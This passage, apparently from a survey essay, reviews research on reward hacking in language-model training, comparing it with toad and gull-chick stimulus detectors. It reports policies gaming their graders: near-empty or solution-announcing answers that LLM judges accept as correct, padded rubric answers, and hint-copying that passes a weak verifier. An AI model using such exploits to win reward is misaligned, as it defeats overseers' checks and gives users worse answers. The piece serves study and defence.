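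Ensembles can't correct an error that all their members share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) used human-labeled comparisons and found several examples of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports the same limit with several language models judging solutions to school math problems. The combined reward was smoother than a single judge's, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

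Another remedy is a divergence budget, which stops the policy from moving too far, but it is hard to know where the peak is. Aouad and colleagues advise letting K grow in line with ln(pM), but p is a simplification in their model, and engineers can't measure it directly. The problem remains without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on the comparisons themselves, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes work in which this method's results get worse as the policy moves far from its start.

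Fresh labels attack the cause more directly, because a new proxy learns from the answers that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by assuming that α and β stay the same from round to round and that distances add up. Splitting a distance d into k rounds, each of length d/k, gives

gold reward = d × (α − β × ln d + β × ln k)

The extra term is β × d × ln k, so fresh labels reduce the losses described by β but do not reduce regression to the mean.

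Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF on small models, with a gold reward model in place of people. Overoptimization shrank with each round, and training each new proxy reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. For most methods, gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. Gao's formula predicts equal gains from rounds of equal length, so its assumptions look too optimistic here.

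Because new labels are expensive, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reused the old ones in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They retrained the proxy partway through policy training, giving more weight to comparisons between answers the current policy was likely to write. In a summarization task with a small model, the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary training.

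Much of that improvement may come from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy rather than the original one. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. The researchers also flattened the weights so strongly that most comparisons probably counted almost equally.

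### Gull chicks and reward models

Gull chicks pecked at the striped rod so often for much the same reason that a proxy overrates long answers. In both cases, certain features went together with the right object or answer over the range in which the evaluator developed, and were then pushed beyond that range. No chick met a striped rod in the wild, and Gao's proxies learned from the answers of a policy not yet optimized against them.

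This analogy covers only part of overoptimization. Regression to the mean happens even with ordinary inputs, whenever someone picks the highest of many noisy scores. An innate spider detector also makes ordinary mistakes, such as reacting to a centipede, but nobody searches through thousands of inputs for the one that triggers it most strongly.

In the animal cases, another party usually finds the gap, such as a biologist whittling models, a lineage of cuckoos or a company testing recipes. In a language model, training itself can find it without an opponent, because each update reinforces high-scoring answers, including those that scored well by mistake. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and they warn that their curves may not hold for models that can.

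That contrast is only partial. Someone who discovers an irresistible snack and learns to buy it again has also found a weak point in their own reward system. And cuckoos may have produced more variations of their call over their evolution than a language model produces answers in any training run.

A clearer difference is that animal responses have a ceiling, such as a chick's maximum pecking rate or a full stomach, while the proxy scores in Gao's experiments kept climbing roughly in proportion to d. An engineer could cap the reward, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their worst case. But below the cap, the proxy can still score worse answers above better ones.

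Learned reward models are faster to repair than evolved reward circuits. Engineers can collect new comparisons and replace a reward model during training, while host birds that lose their young to cuckoos may need many generations to evolve a defense.

The animal evidence is also much more limited where the comparison matters most. Ross-Smith counted pecks, which correspond to the proxy score, but did not separately measure how much food the pecking would bring. Hall's diet trial measured both calories eaten and weight gained, but it compared only two diets, so it can't show whether there is a peak or where it would be.

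## Searching reward models for the inputs they score highest

A policy in training finds a reward model's mistakes only among answers it is fairly likely to write. Researchers can instead feed inputs directly into the reward model to see which ones it scores highest and lowest. This can uncover mistakes before anyone trains a policy against the reward model, though some may involve inputs that no policy would produce in training.

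### Every possible one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, searched ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama language models. Nine came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The Llama models have about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma models about 256,000, including word fragments, code fragments, emoji and blank spaces.

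The two smallest models, which share a developer, mostly gave their highest scores to sensible answers. One favored "love", "wonder" and "hope", along with "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that every stranger has a life as complex as one's own. The other favored "freedom" and "opportunity". Their lowest scores differed more, going to slurs and words for violent crimes in the first model and to scraps of code in the second. The first also put "blacks" among its lowest-scored answers, and the second scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists" and nearly every scrap of code.

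Christian and colleagues think this comes from the training data. Words for minority groups often appear in the unsafe answers that raters reject, so a reward model can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of a bad answer. Hate-speech filters have learned the same false association.

Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which could be partly because cheerful words are more common in English. After the researchers allowed for this, the effect remained in two of the ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing ever, five for the "greatest" and eight for the "worst". They suspect the effect comes from the underlying language model, which learned during pretraining how often each word occurs.

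Evasive answers were another weak point. "Depends" and "impossible" scored well both as the best thing ever and as the worst.

The researchers compared the reward models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. On average, a reward model put about 65% of pairs in the same order as the visitors (a rank correlation of 0.29), where guessing would give 50%. Any two reward models agreed on about 78% of pairs. "Unconditional love" ranked first for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book "Gödel, Escher, Bach" for another. The visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd out of more than 7,000 topics, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591.

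The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, so some disagreement is expected. The models' rankings differed most from the visitors' on the worst topics. The visitors ranked "The Holocaust" last, but most models ranked it substantially higher. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may come from always asking raters which answer is better and never which is worse. If so, reward models are least precise when ranking bad answers, where precision matters most for preventing harm.

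### Longer strings

Scoring every possible string is impractical for longer answers, so the researchers used a guided search. It starts from a filler string and uses the reward model's gradient, which shows how small changes would move the score, to choose a token to replace. It repeats this step many times. The search requires access to the reward model's parameters.

They ran the search on the smallest model. "LOVE" scored about 4.6, and a three-token string of "LIFE" and formatting marks scored 9.4. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the model predicts that raters would prefer the second string 99% of the time. Longer high-scoring strings were ungrammatical mixtures of praise, emoji and remarks about how subjective the question was. One answer to the "worst thing" question scored 7.5 partly because it included a claim that it was a famous response that wins.

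Christian and colleagues call such strings "superstimuli". Like the gull chicks' striped rod, they combine many features that usually accompany the right object. A trained policy might never write them, since the KL penalty keeps it close to ordinary text. The researchers say it is unclear how much these findings matter during training.

### Graders that accept almost nothing

In one case, training did lead a policy to exploit this kind of flaw. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy whose answers collapsed to fewer than 30 tokens during training. The policy had learned to write a phrase announcing a solution and then stop. The grader, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking these answers correct, although its prompt included the right answer for comparison.

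The researchers then tested ten near-empty responses. Some were a blank space or a single punctuation mark, and the others were phrases in four languages that introduce a solution. They gave these responses to a range of graders on five sets of questions, three of them mathematical, and counted how often each grader accepted them.

| Grader | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case | Agreement with people on ordinary answers |
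|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted two thirds of the near-empty answers, even though its kappa makes it look like an excellent grader. Checking a grader on ordinary answers doesn't reveal this flaw, because those answers aren't empty. All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models.

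Two common precautions did not reliably help. Having the graders reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five lowered the large Qwen model's average to 50.9% but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving the question out of the prompt cut the large model's rate on school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. A grader that sees the question may work out its own solution and compare that with the reference answer. On open-ended general questions, where answers are often impossible to grade without the question, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

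The researchers also searched for other expressions that a language model represents similarly to the ten phrases, and one of these new expressions fooled GPT-4o on 16.1% of the school mathematics questions.

### Retraining on the failures

Adversarial training takes inputs that fool a model, labels them correctly, and adds them to the model's training data. Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train the small Qwen model as a specialized grader. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labeled those sentences as incorrect answers. None of the sentences matched any of the ten test responses.

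| Version of the 7-billion-parameter model | Accepted, average | Accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as a grader | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained on those plus 20,000 opening sentences | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from ordinary training as a grader. The added examples removed most of the remaining errors, chiefly on the open-ended questions, where the average fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. They also helped against inputs they did not resemble, such as a blank space, which the specialized grader accepted 11.5% of the time on the open-ended questions and the retrained grader accepted 0.1% of the time.

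The added examples did not make the grader too strict. On a public test of graders, its accuracy was 94.5% with them and 95.0% without them. On a harder version, it was 84.4% with them and 82.5% without them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on the same data was slightly easier to fool, with an average of 0.8%.

All ten test responses were nearly empty, so these results provide little evidence about long answers that only look like solutions. Zhao and colleagues suggest that phrases near the end of an answer, such as a claim to have checked the work, may also mislead graders, but leave this to future work. Rubrics have a similar problem, which Shan and Shao describe as overfitting to one brittle list of criteria.

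### What a toad counts as prey

The common toad's prey detector is a much narrower evaluator, and researchers have measured its errors for decades. Jörg-Peter Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* summarizes work that began in the 1960s. In these experiments, a toad sits in a glass vessel while a piece of black cardboard circles it against a white background, and the experimenter counts how often the toad turns to follow it.

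Toads often turn toward a strip that moves along its long axis, as a worm does, but almost never toward the same strip when it is upright and moving sideways. They respond more to an object as it gets longer along its direction of movement, up to a limit, and less as it gets longer across that direction. The strip's orientation matters only relative to its movement, so toads stop treating a horizontal strip as prey when it moves up or down. They make this distinction from the time they leave the water, before they have caught any prey.

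Ewert's group traced this to neurons in the optic tectum, the toad's version of the superior colliculus. In freely moving toads, these neurons fired strongly just before the toad turned toward a worm-like strip. They fired only one or two impulses for the upright strip, and the toad sat motionless. Input from within the tectum excites these neurons, and input from a neighboring region, the pretectal thalamus, inhibits them. When the researchers destroyed that region, the neurons fired in strong bursts and the toads no longer told the two strips apart.

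Most of the detector's errors follow from these few measurements. A toad turns toward cardboard or a leaf in the wind, and it overlooks an insect that holds still. If the strip is white on a black background, the toad distinguishes shapes less sharply and aims at the trailing end, so it usually snaps behind the strip.

Other animals have similarly narrow detectors. *The dual rod system of amphibians supports colour discrimination* quotes a classic paper by Jerome Lettvin and colleagues, who found that any small moving object could easily fool a frog. The error is so reliable that researchers test how well amphibians see by checking whether they snap at a dummy. In *A dedicated visual pathway for prey detection in larval zebrafish*, young fish hunted white dots on a screen most when the dots were 3 degrees wide and moved at 90 degrees a second. They responded much less to dots 10 degrees wide,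 and very little to speeds below 12 or above 360 degrees a second.

### Counting the ways to fool each

Suppose a toad can distinguish 20 levels of each of four features: length along the direction of movement, length across it, speed and contrast. That makes 20⁴, or 160,000, combinations, about as many as the single tokens that Christian and colleagues tried on each reward model. A string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰ possibilities. At an assumed million inputs a second, an exhaustive search would take 0.16 seconds for the toad's combinations and about 3 × 10³⁶ years for the ten-token strings.

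| Tokens in the string | Possible strings | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 10 | 10⁵⁰ | 3 × 10³⁶ years |

This comparison isn't quite fair, because it counts features for the toad and raw inputs for the reward model. A toad's eye can also receive a huge number of inputs, since a grid of 170 points, each light or dark, can show more than 10⁵⁰ patterns. But four features predict most of what the toad will do with them, and nobody has found a comparably short list for a reward model. The number of possible strings also doesn't measure how many of them a reward model gets wrong, and the guided search tried only a tiny fraction of them to find high-scoring strings.

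The toad experiments mostly support the idea that a narrow detector is easy to fool, but mostly in ways already known. In *Configurational pattern discrimination responsible for dishabituation in common toads Bufo bufo (L.)*, Wang and Ewert (1992) used worm-like shapes that toads at first turned toward about equally often. After a toad had lost interest in one shape, certain others could revive its response, but often not when the order was reversed. A separate system seems to make these finer distinctions. A computer model of the toad's visual system correctly predicted that a pair of triangles would swap ranks when the contrast was reversed, but wrongly predicted that a triangle and a rectangle would swap ranks at half the size. The researchers could not fully predict even this small brain from its known wiring. However, the surprises concerned which worm-like dummy worked best, and no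 new kind of object turned out to count as prey.

The matching claim about learned models is that they should resist crude fakes because they use far more evidence. The one-word search gives this some support, since two small reward models picked sensible words out of more than 100,000 candidates. The near-empty answers count against it, since a large language model that agreed closely with human graders accepted a blank space most of the time, and a blank space is a cruder fake than a cardboard strip. Evidently, a model doesn't always use the evidence available to it, especially on inputs unlike those it learned to judge. Specialized training removed most of this particular weakness, which suggests that resistance to crude fakes depends heavily on training against them.

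Finding unknown errors remains hard. Christian and colleagues scored every one-token answer to a few prompts. For longer answers, a guided search can find a bad string that scores highly, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

### Copies and individuals

Every copy of a reward model normally gives the same input the same score, so a string that gets a mistakenly high score from one copy gets it from all of them, every time. A toad, by contrast, loses interest. In Wang and Ewert's experiments, toads that had turned to follow a dummy 20 to 40 times in the first minute usually dropped below three turns a minute within an hour, though the time varied with each toad's motivation. Wang and Ewert suggest that this stops a toad from endlessly pursuing leaves.

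Separately trained reward models differ, as the EloEverything rankings show, so a string that one model wrongly scores high may not score high on another. But Christian and colleagues found that models built on the same base language model ranked tokens more alike than their leaderboard positions alone would predict. The models in an ensemble with a common base may therefore share more flaws than the ensemble's size suggests.

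Variation among common toads gives them little protection, because the preference for worm-like movement is typical of the whole species. A cardboard strip should work on nearly any hungry common toad. Ewert found larger differences between species, with the sharpest discrimination in common toads and the weakest in water frogs. An individual's threshold for hunting also changes with the season. During mating, toads respond mainly to objects the size of a mate, and it takes a much stronger stimulus to make them hunt.

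## Language models that grade with rubrics

Graders can accept a blank space as correct even when they are given the correct answer, and many requests have no correct answer to give them. Medical advice, for example, can be accurate but incomplete, or complete but so long that the reader misses the point. For such tasks, rubric-based reinforcement learning rewards each answer according to the weighted share of a rubric's criteria that it meets.

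Shan and Shao report that several production models now use rubrics or something like them in training. DeepSeek-V4 does so for tasks whose answers are hard to verify, and GLM-5 for qualities such as creativity and consistency in long conversations. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that rubrics help even when a program can check the final answer, because a right-or-wrong result doesn't describe the reasoning behind it.

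### Putting a concept into the reward

An engineer who wants answers about a treatment to state its main risk can write "states the main risk" in a rubric and start rewarding answers for it the same day. A language model that has read a great deal of medical text already has a usable concept of a main risk, so the engineer doesn't need the learned predictor that a brain would need in Byrnes's account. The engineer also doesn't have to find the concept inside a network, as Turner's engineer would, because the grader can work from its name.

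The reward still depends only on the text. A policy earns the credit by writing a sentence that the grader accepts as a statement of the main risk, but that sentence may not tell patients what they need to know.

A reward model can also respond to abstract qualities, but it has to infer them from raters' choices, whereas a rubric states the reason for the reward. Because expert rubrics are expensive, many teams have a language model write them. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), an early account of the method, gives the model the question and a reference answer and asks it to write criteria and label each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The instructions class critical facts as Essential and conciseness, if brevity is valued, as Optional.

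### Grading errors that training finds

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether this kind of training improves answers or only raises the grader's scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained on each subject once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

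Every 25 training steps, the training grader and a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same policy answers to 300 test prompts against the same rubrics. Any gap between the training grader's score and the panel's score therefore comes from the grading.

The team's main measure concerns the criteria that the policy has only just learned to satisfy:

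exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training grader accepts it now but did not at the previous check. For example, if the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and all three panel models reject criteria that make up 8 of that weight, the exploitation rate is 8/20, or 40%.

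| Grader in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise is better evidence of hacking than the starting level. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted a criterion in only about a tenth of its medical judgments. But the original model met few of the criteria, so those mistakes were already a large share of what the grader accepted. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and climbed by about 25 points.

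Under the weak grader, the training score kept rising to the end while the panel's score leveled off. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, showed a similar split. The policy trained with the weak grader went from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. It lost about a fifth of its gain (Mahmoud and colleagues report 25%, but their table gives less) and still finished above its starting score. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.316.

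The results for the strong grader are harder to interpret, because the panel may not be a better judge than GPT-OSS-120B. The team scored each grader out of 100 on its agreement with experts' pass or fail labels, weighting passes and fails equally. In medicine, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. Some of the 15–21% could therefore be the panel's mistakes, though requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes the count conservative.

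Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model explain each of 53,447 wrongly credited criteria and sorted the explanations into three types. One of their sample criteria requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. Invented answers to this criterion show how each type works.

- **Partial credit (36.0%).** The answer states that plasma rises more than red cells but leaves out the dilution, and the grader accepts it anyway. The grading instructions say explicitly that every part must be present.
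- **Reading in what is missing (34.6%).** The answer mentions that blood counts often fall in pregnancy, and the grader infers the rest.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer says that pregnancy changes the blood, and the grader accepts it because the topic is right.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both graders and hardly changed during training. The policy seems to have found more cases of the same few weaknesses rather than new kinds.

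Running a panel is expensive, so the team also devised a warning sign that needs no grader. They show the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. In all four runs, this measure tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of it, while the training grader's score gave no indication that training should stop.

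In this test, the panel gave the original model 0.75 when it could see the medical rubrics. After training with the weak grader, the model never scored above about 0.38 without the rubrics in view. It could already meet most of the criteria when told what they were, so not knowing them accounted for much of the shortfall.

### How soon a policy finds a flaw

In ordinary training nobody knows which of a grader's biases the policy will find, or when. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. They computed the reward as

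reward = ordinary grader's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second grader finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was either certain words, phrases that bless the reader, praise of the answer itself, or a particular layout. They trained Qwen3-4B with one bias at a time on two tasks, medical conversations from HealthBench and instruction following from a dataset called VerInstruct. Hacking began, by their definition, when the gap between the full reward and the ordinary score passed a threshold and the feature had also become common among high-scoring answers.

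| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

An odds ratio above 1 means the feature appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones during the first 60 steps. The policy was slowest to exploit self-praise, which at first appeared mostly in bad answers, so training on the ordinary score discouraged it. The pattern isn't perfect, and it comes from six runs of one small model. If it holds more widely, policies first find the biases that accompany good work, and these may also be the hardest to notice.

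No hacking appeared in the two remaining runs, blessings on VerInstruct and layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely to learn that they were rewarded. The layout bias on VerInstruct also spread unusually slowly once the policy had found it. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

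Self-praise did the most damage. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bias. On a separate test of instruction following, the self-praise policy from VerInstruct scored 23.7, also below the original model's 31.7.

These biases are easier to isolate than those of a real grader, whose preferences are mixed together. The "ordinary" grader here presumably had some biases too. But planting biases lets researchers test detectors, because the starting step is known. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the training logs without seeing the planted bonus, compares early answers with late ones, and narrows down when the change began. Its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. Language models that checked each step in isolation missed three of the six cases, probably because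 a change of style shows up only in comparison with earlier answers.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a grader that applied every criterion perfectly would reward a bad answer if the rubric had no criterion for what was wrong with it. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports an early sign of this problem, in which models rewarded for completing checklists sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself.

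Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the problem in their medical run with the strong grader. The three panel models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's, with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
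| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The team traces this to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. After training, the policy met 42.5% of the "contains" criteria, up from 27.6%, with the biggest gain in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. It met 49.6% of the criteria for correctness or omission, down slightly from 51.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

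Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. When a rubric is mostly a list of things to mention, a policy can raise its score by mentioning more of them.

An invented example shows how this favors a worse answer. Someone taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The short answer is "No, the two together can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually safer." The long answer gives the same warning and alternative, lists three signs of bleeding, and recommends asking a doctor. It also says that taking the two drugs a few hours apart removes the risk, which is false and dangerous.

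| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Lists at least three signs of bleeding | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Recommends asking a doctor or pharmacist | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Contains no false medical statement | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 9 |

The dangerous answer wins by 9 to 7 even though every judgment in the table is correct, so a better grader would not change the result. The short answer would win only if the last criterion had a weight above 3, more than a quarter of the total. Ross-Smith's gull chicks seemed to add up separate features in the same way.

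The real evidence is less clear-cut than the example. Within a prompt, answers that met more "contains" criteria were longer and made more claims, including more false ones, but the share of claims that were false did not change. The added text seems to have been about as reliable as the rest. The team acknowledges that these findings are correlational, and it ran each training setup only once.

The prompt for the judges without a rubric told them to score conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges with these instructions will tend to rate the trained policy's answers lower, so the 78.4% depends partly on the prompt. No people compared the answers. Still, a rating system that ignored length would have missed a real problem, because few patients want an answer nearly three times as long that is no more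 accurate.

On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's rubrics, which put 22.5% of their weight on correctness and things to avoid. But those rubrics cannot explain the smaller fall in the overall rating, because the training did not use them and the judges who gave that rating had no rubric. The kind of question probably matters too.

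A stronger grader reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak grader and 0.31 with the strong one. The original model's answers still won most comparisons in all four runs. A stronger grader judges more accurately whether an answer meets a criterion, but it can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions.

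### Changing the rubric

One way to find missing criteria is to look, before training starts, for bad answers that the rubric scores highly. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and gets full marks because the rubric checks only the capital. In the paper's system, one language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. A separate judge confirms the defect, and another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. This repeats for up to seven rounds.

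The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. Rubrics from a single prompt to a language model picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, the best existing method 74.0%, and the attacked and repaired rubrics 77.1%. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. The method can repair only defects that the attacking model finds and the judge recognizes. A criterion that checks one fact, such as where Paris is, also doesn't catch other false claims, so a rubric probably needs a general criterion for accuracy with enough weight to affect the score.

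*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that the criteria stay the same throughout training. If many rubrics include "well-organized", a policy that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary earns that credit each time. The method removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a shortcut earns credit only some of the time. It removes the same part for all answers to one prompt to keep the comparison fair.

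They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and checked them on other benchmarks with a stronger judge. For the largest model without dropout, the stronger judge's score in medicine peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points when the team dropped about half of the criteria. Dropping 60% was worse than dropping none, presumably because the remaining criteria covered too little. Random dropout also cannot add criteria that a rubric lacks. The stronger judge worked from rubrics too, so these results mostly concern errors in grading.

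Other methods add criteria while the policy is training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) has a language model compare pairs of answers and write new criteria that capture the differences. On a test that used none of the new criteria, Qwen-2.5-7B trained this way did better than the same model trained on fixed, human-written rubrics.

Old criteria can also stop being useful, since a criterion that every sampled answer meets has no effect once the trainer subtracts the group's average. *RARE* (2026) reports that, as training went on, more and more of the initial criteria had given full credit to all eight sampled scripts at least once. *EvoRubric* (2026) removes such criteria from its changing set, and *SERPO* (2026) ranks criteria for removal if they fail to separate stronger answers from weaker ones.

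Shan and Shao warn that a rubric and a policy that change together can reinforce each other's errors. More specifically, removing criteria that no longer distinguish between answers can remove ones that are still needed. If no answer in a batch contains a false statement, a criterion against false statements could be removed, and nothing would then penalize the first answer that contains one. *EvoRubric* keeps a base set of criteria fixed throughout training, which protects against this only if the base set includes such a criterion.

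## Unit tests and proof checkers as reward

A rubric that changes during training can pick up new faults. A verifier avoids this because it is an ordinary program that gives the same output the same score throughout training. In this respect, it is more like an innate circuit, such as the toad's prey detector, than a reward model is. Researchers call training on a verifier's rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

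### How a program turns an answer into 0 or 1

A **test suite** runs the code in a model's answer on inputs chosen in advance and compares the results with the expected ones. Usually the model gets the reward only if every test passes, though some trainers set the reward to the fraction of tests passed.

An **answer matcher** extracts the final answer from a response to a question, such as a math problem, converts it to a standard form so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as equal, and compares it with a stored answer. It doesn't check the reasoning, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still earns a reward of 1.

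A **proof checker** needs both the problem and the solution written in a formal language such as Lean. It checks that each step follows from axioms or earlier results by one of a fixed set of rules, and a single invalid step means a reward of 0.

A verifier can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). False positives are common in test suites because a few tests cannot cover every input. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two public collections of coding tasks, in which the tests for 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

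These errors also repeat, because a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Random errors tend to cancel out, and earlier work found that RLVR loses little when up to 15% of verdicts are flipped at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic errors in a verifier for a simple task. Training slowed down, got stuck or collapsed depending on the pattern of errors, and the overall error rate did not predict which of these happened.

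### Checking two digits out of twelve

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, built a task whose verifier accepts some wrong answers. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, and six digits to apply it to. Suppose the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, and the digits are 1 2 2 1 1 2. The right answer is 12 21 21 12 12 21, but the verifier checks only the last pair. The prompt also contains a hint, a complete answer with the right last pair but a wrong beginning.

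| Answer | How the model got it | Digits right | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 21 21 12 12 21 | Applied the rule | 12 of 12 | 1 |
| 11 11 11 11 11 21 | Copied the hint | 7 of 12 | 1 |
| 12 21 21 12 12 22 | Slipped on the last digit | 11 of 12 | 0 |

There are 2¹², or 4,096, possible answers. The verifier accepts the 1,024 that end in 21, and only one of those is correct.

The researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, on examples of all three kinds of answer, then ran 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with 16 answers in each. On new prompts, the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The same thing happened in all five runs.

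Suppose a model writes ten answers to a prompt. The checker accepts three correct answers and four copied ones, and rejects the other three. The average reward is 0.7, so each accepted answer gets a push of 1 − 0.7 = +0.3 and each rejected answer gets −0.7. There are more copies than correct answers, so copying gets a total push of 1.2 and applying the rule gets 0.9, and the next round will probably contain still more copies.

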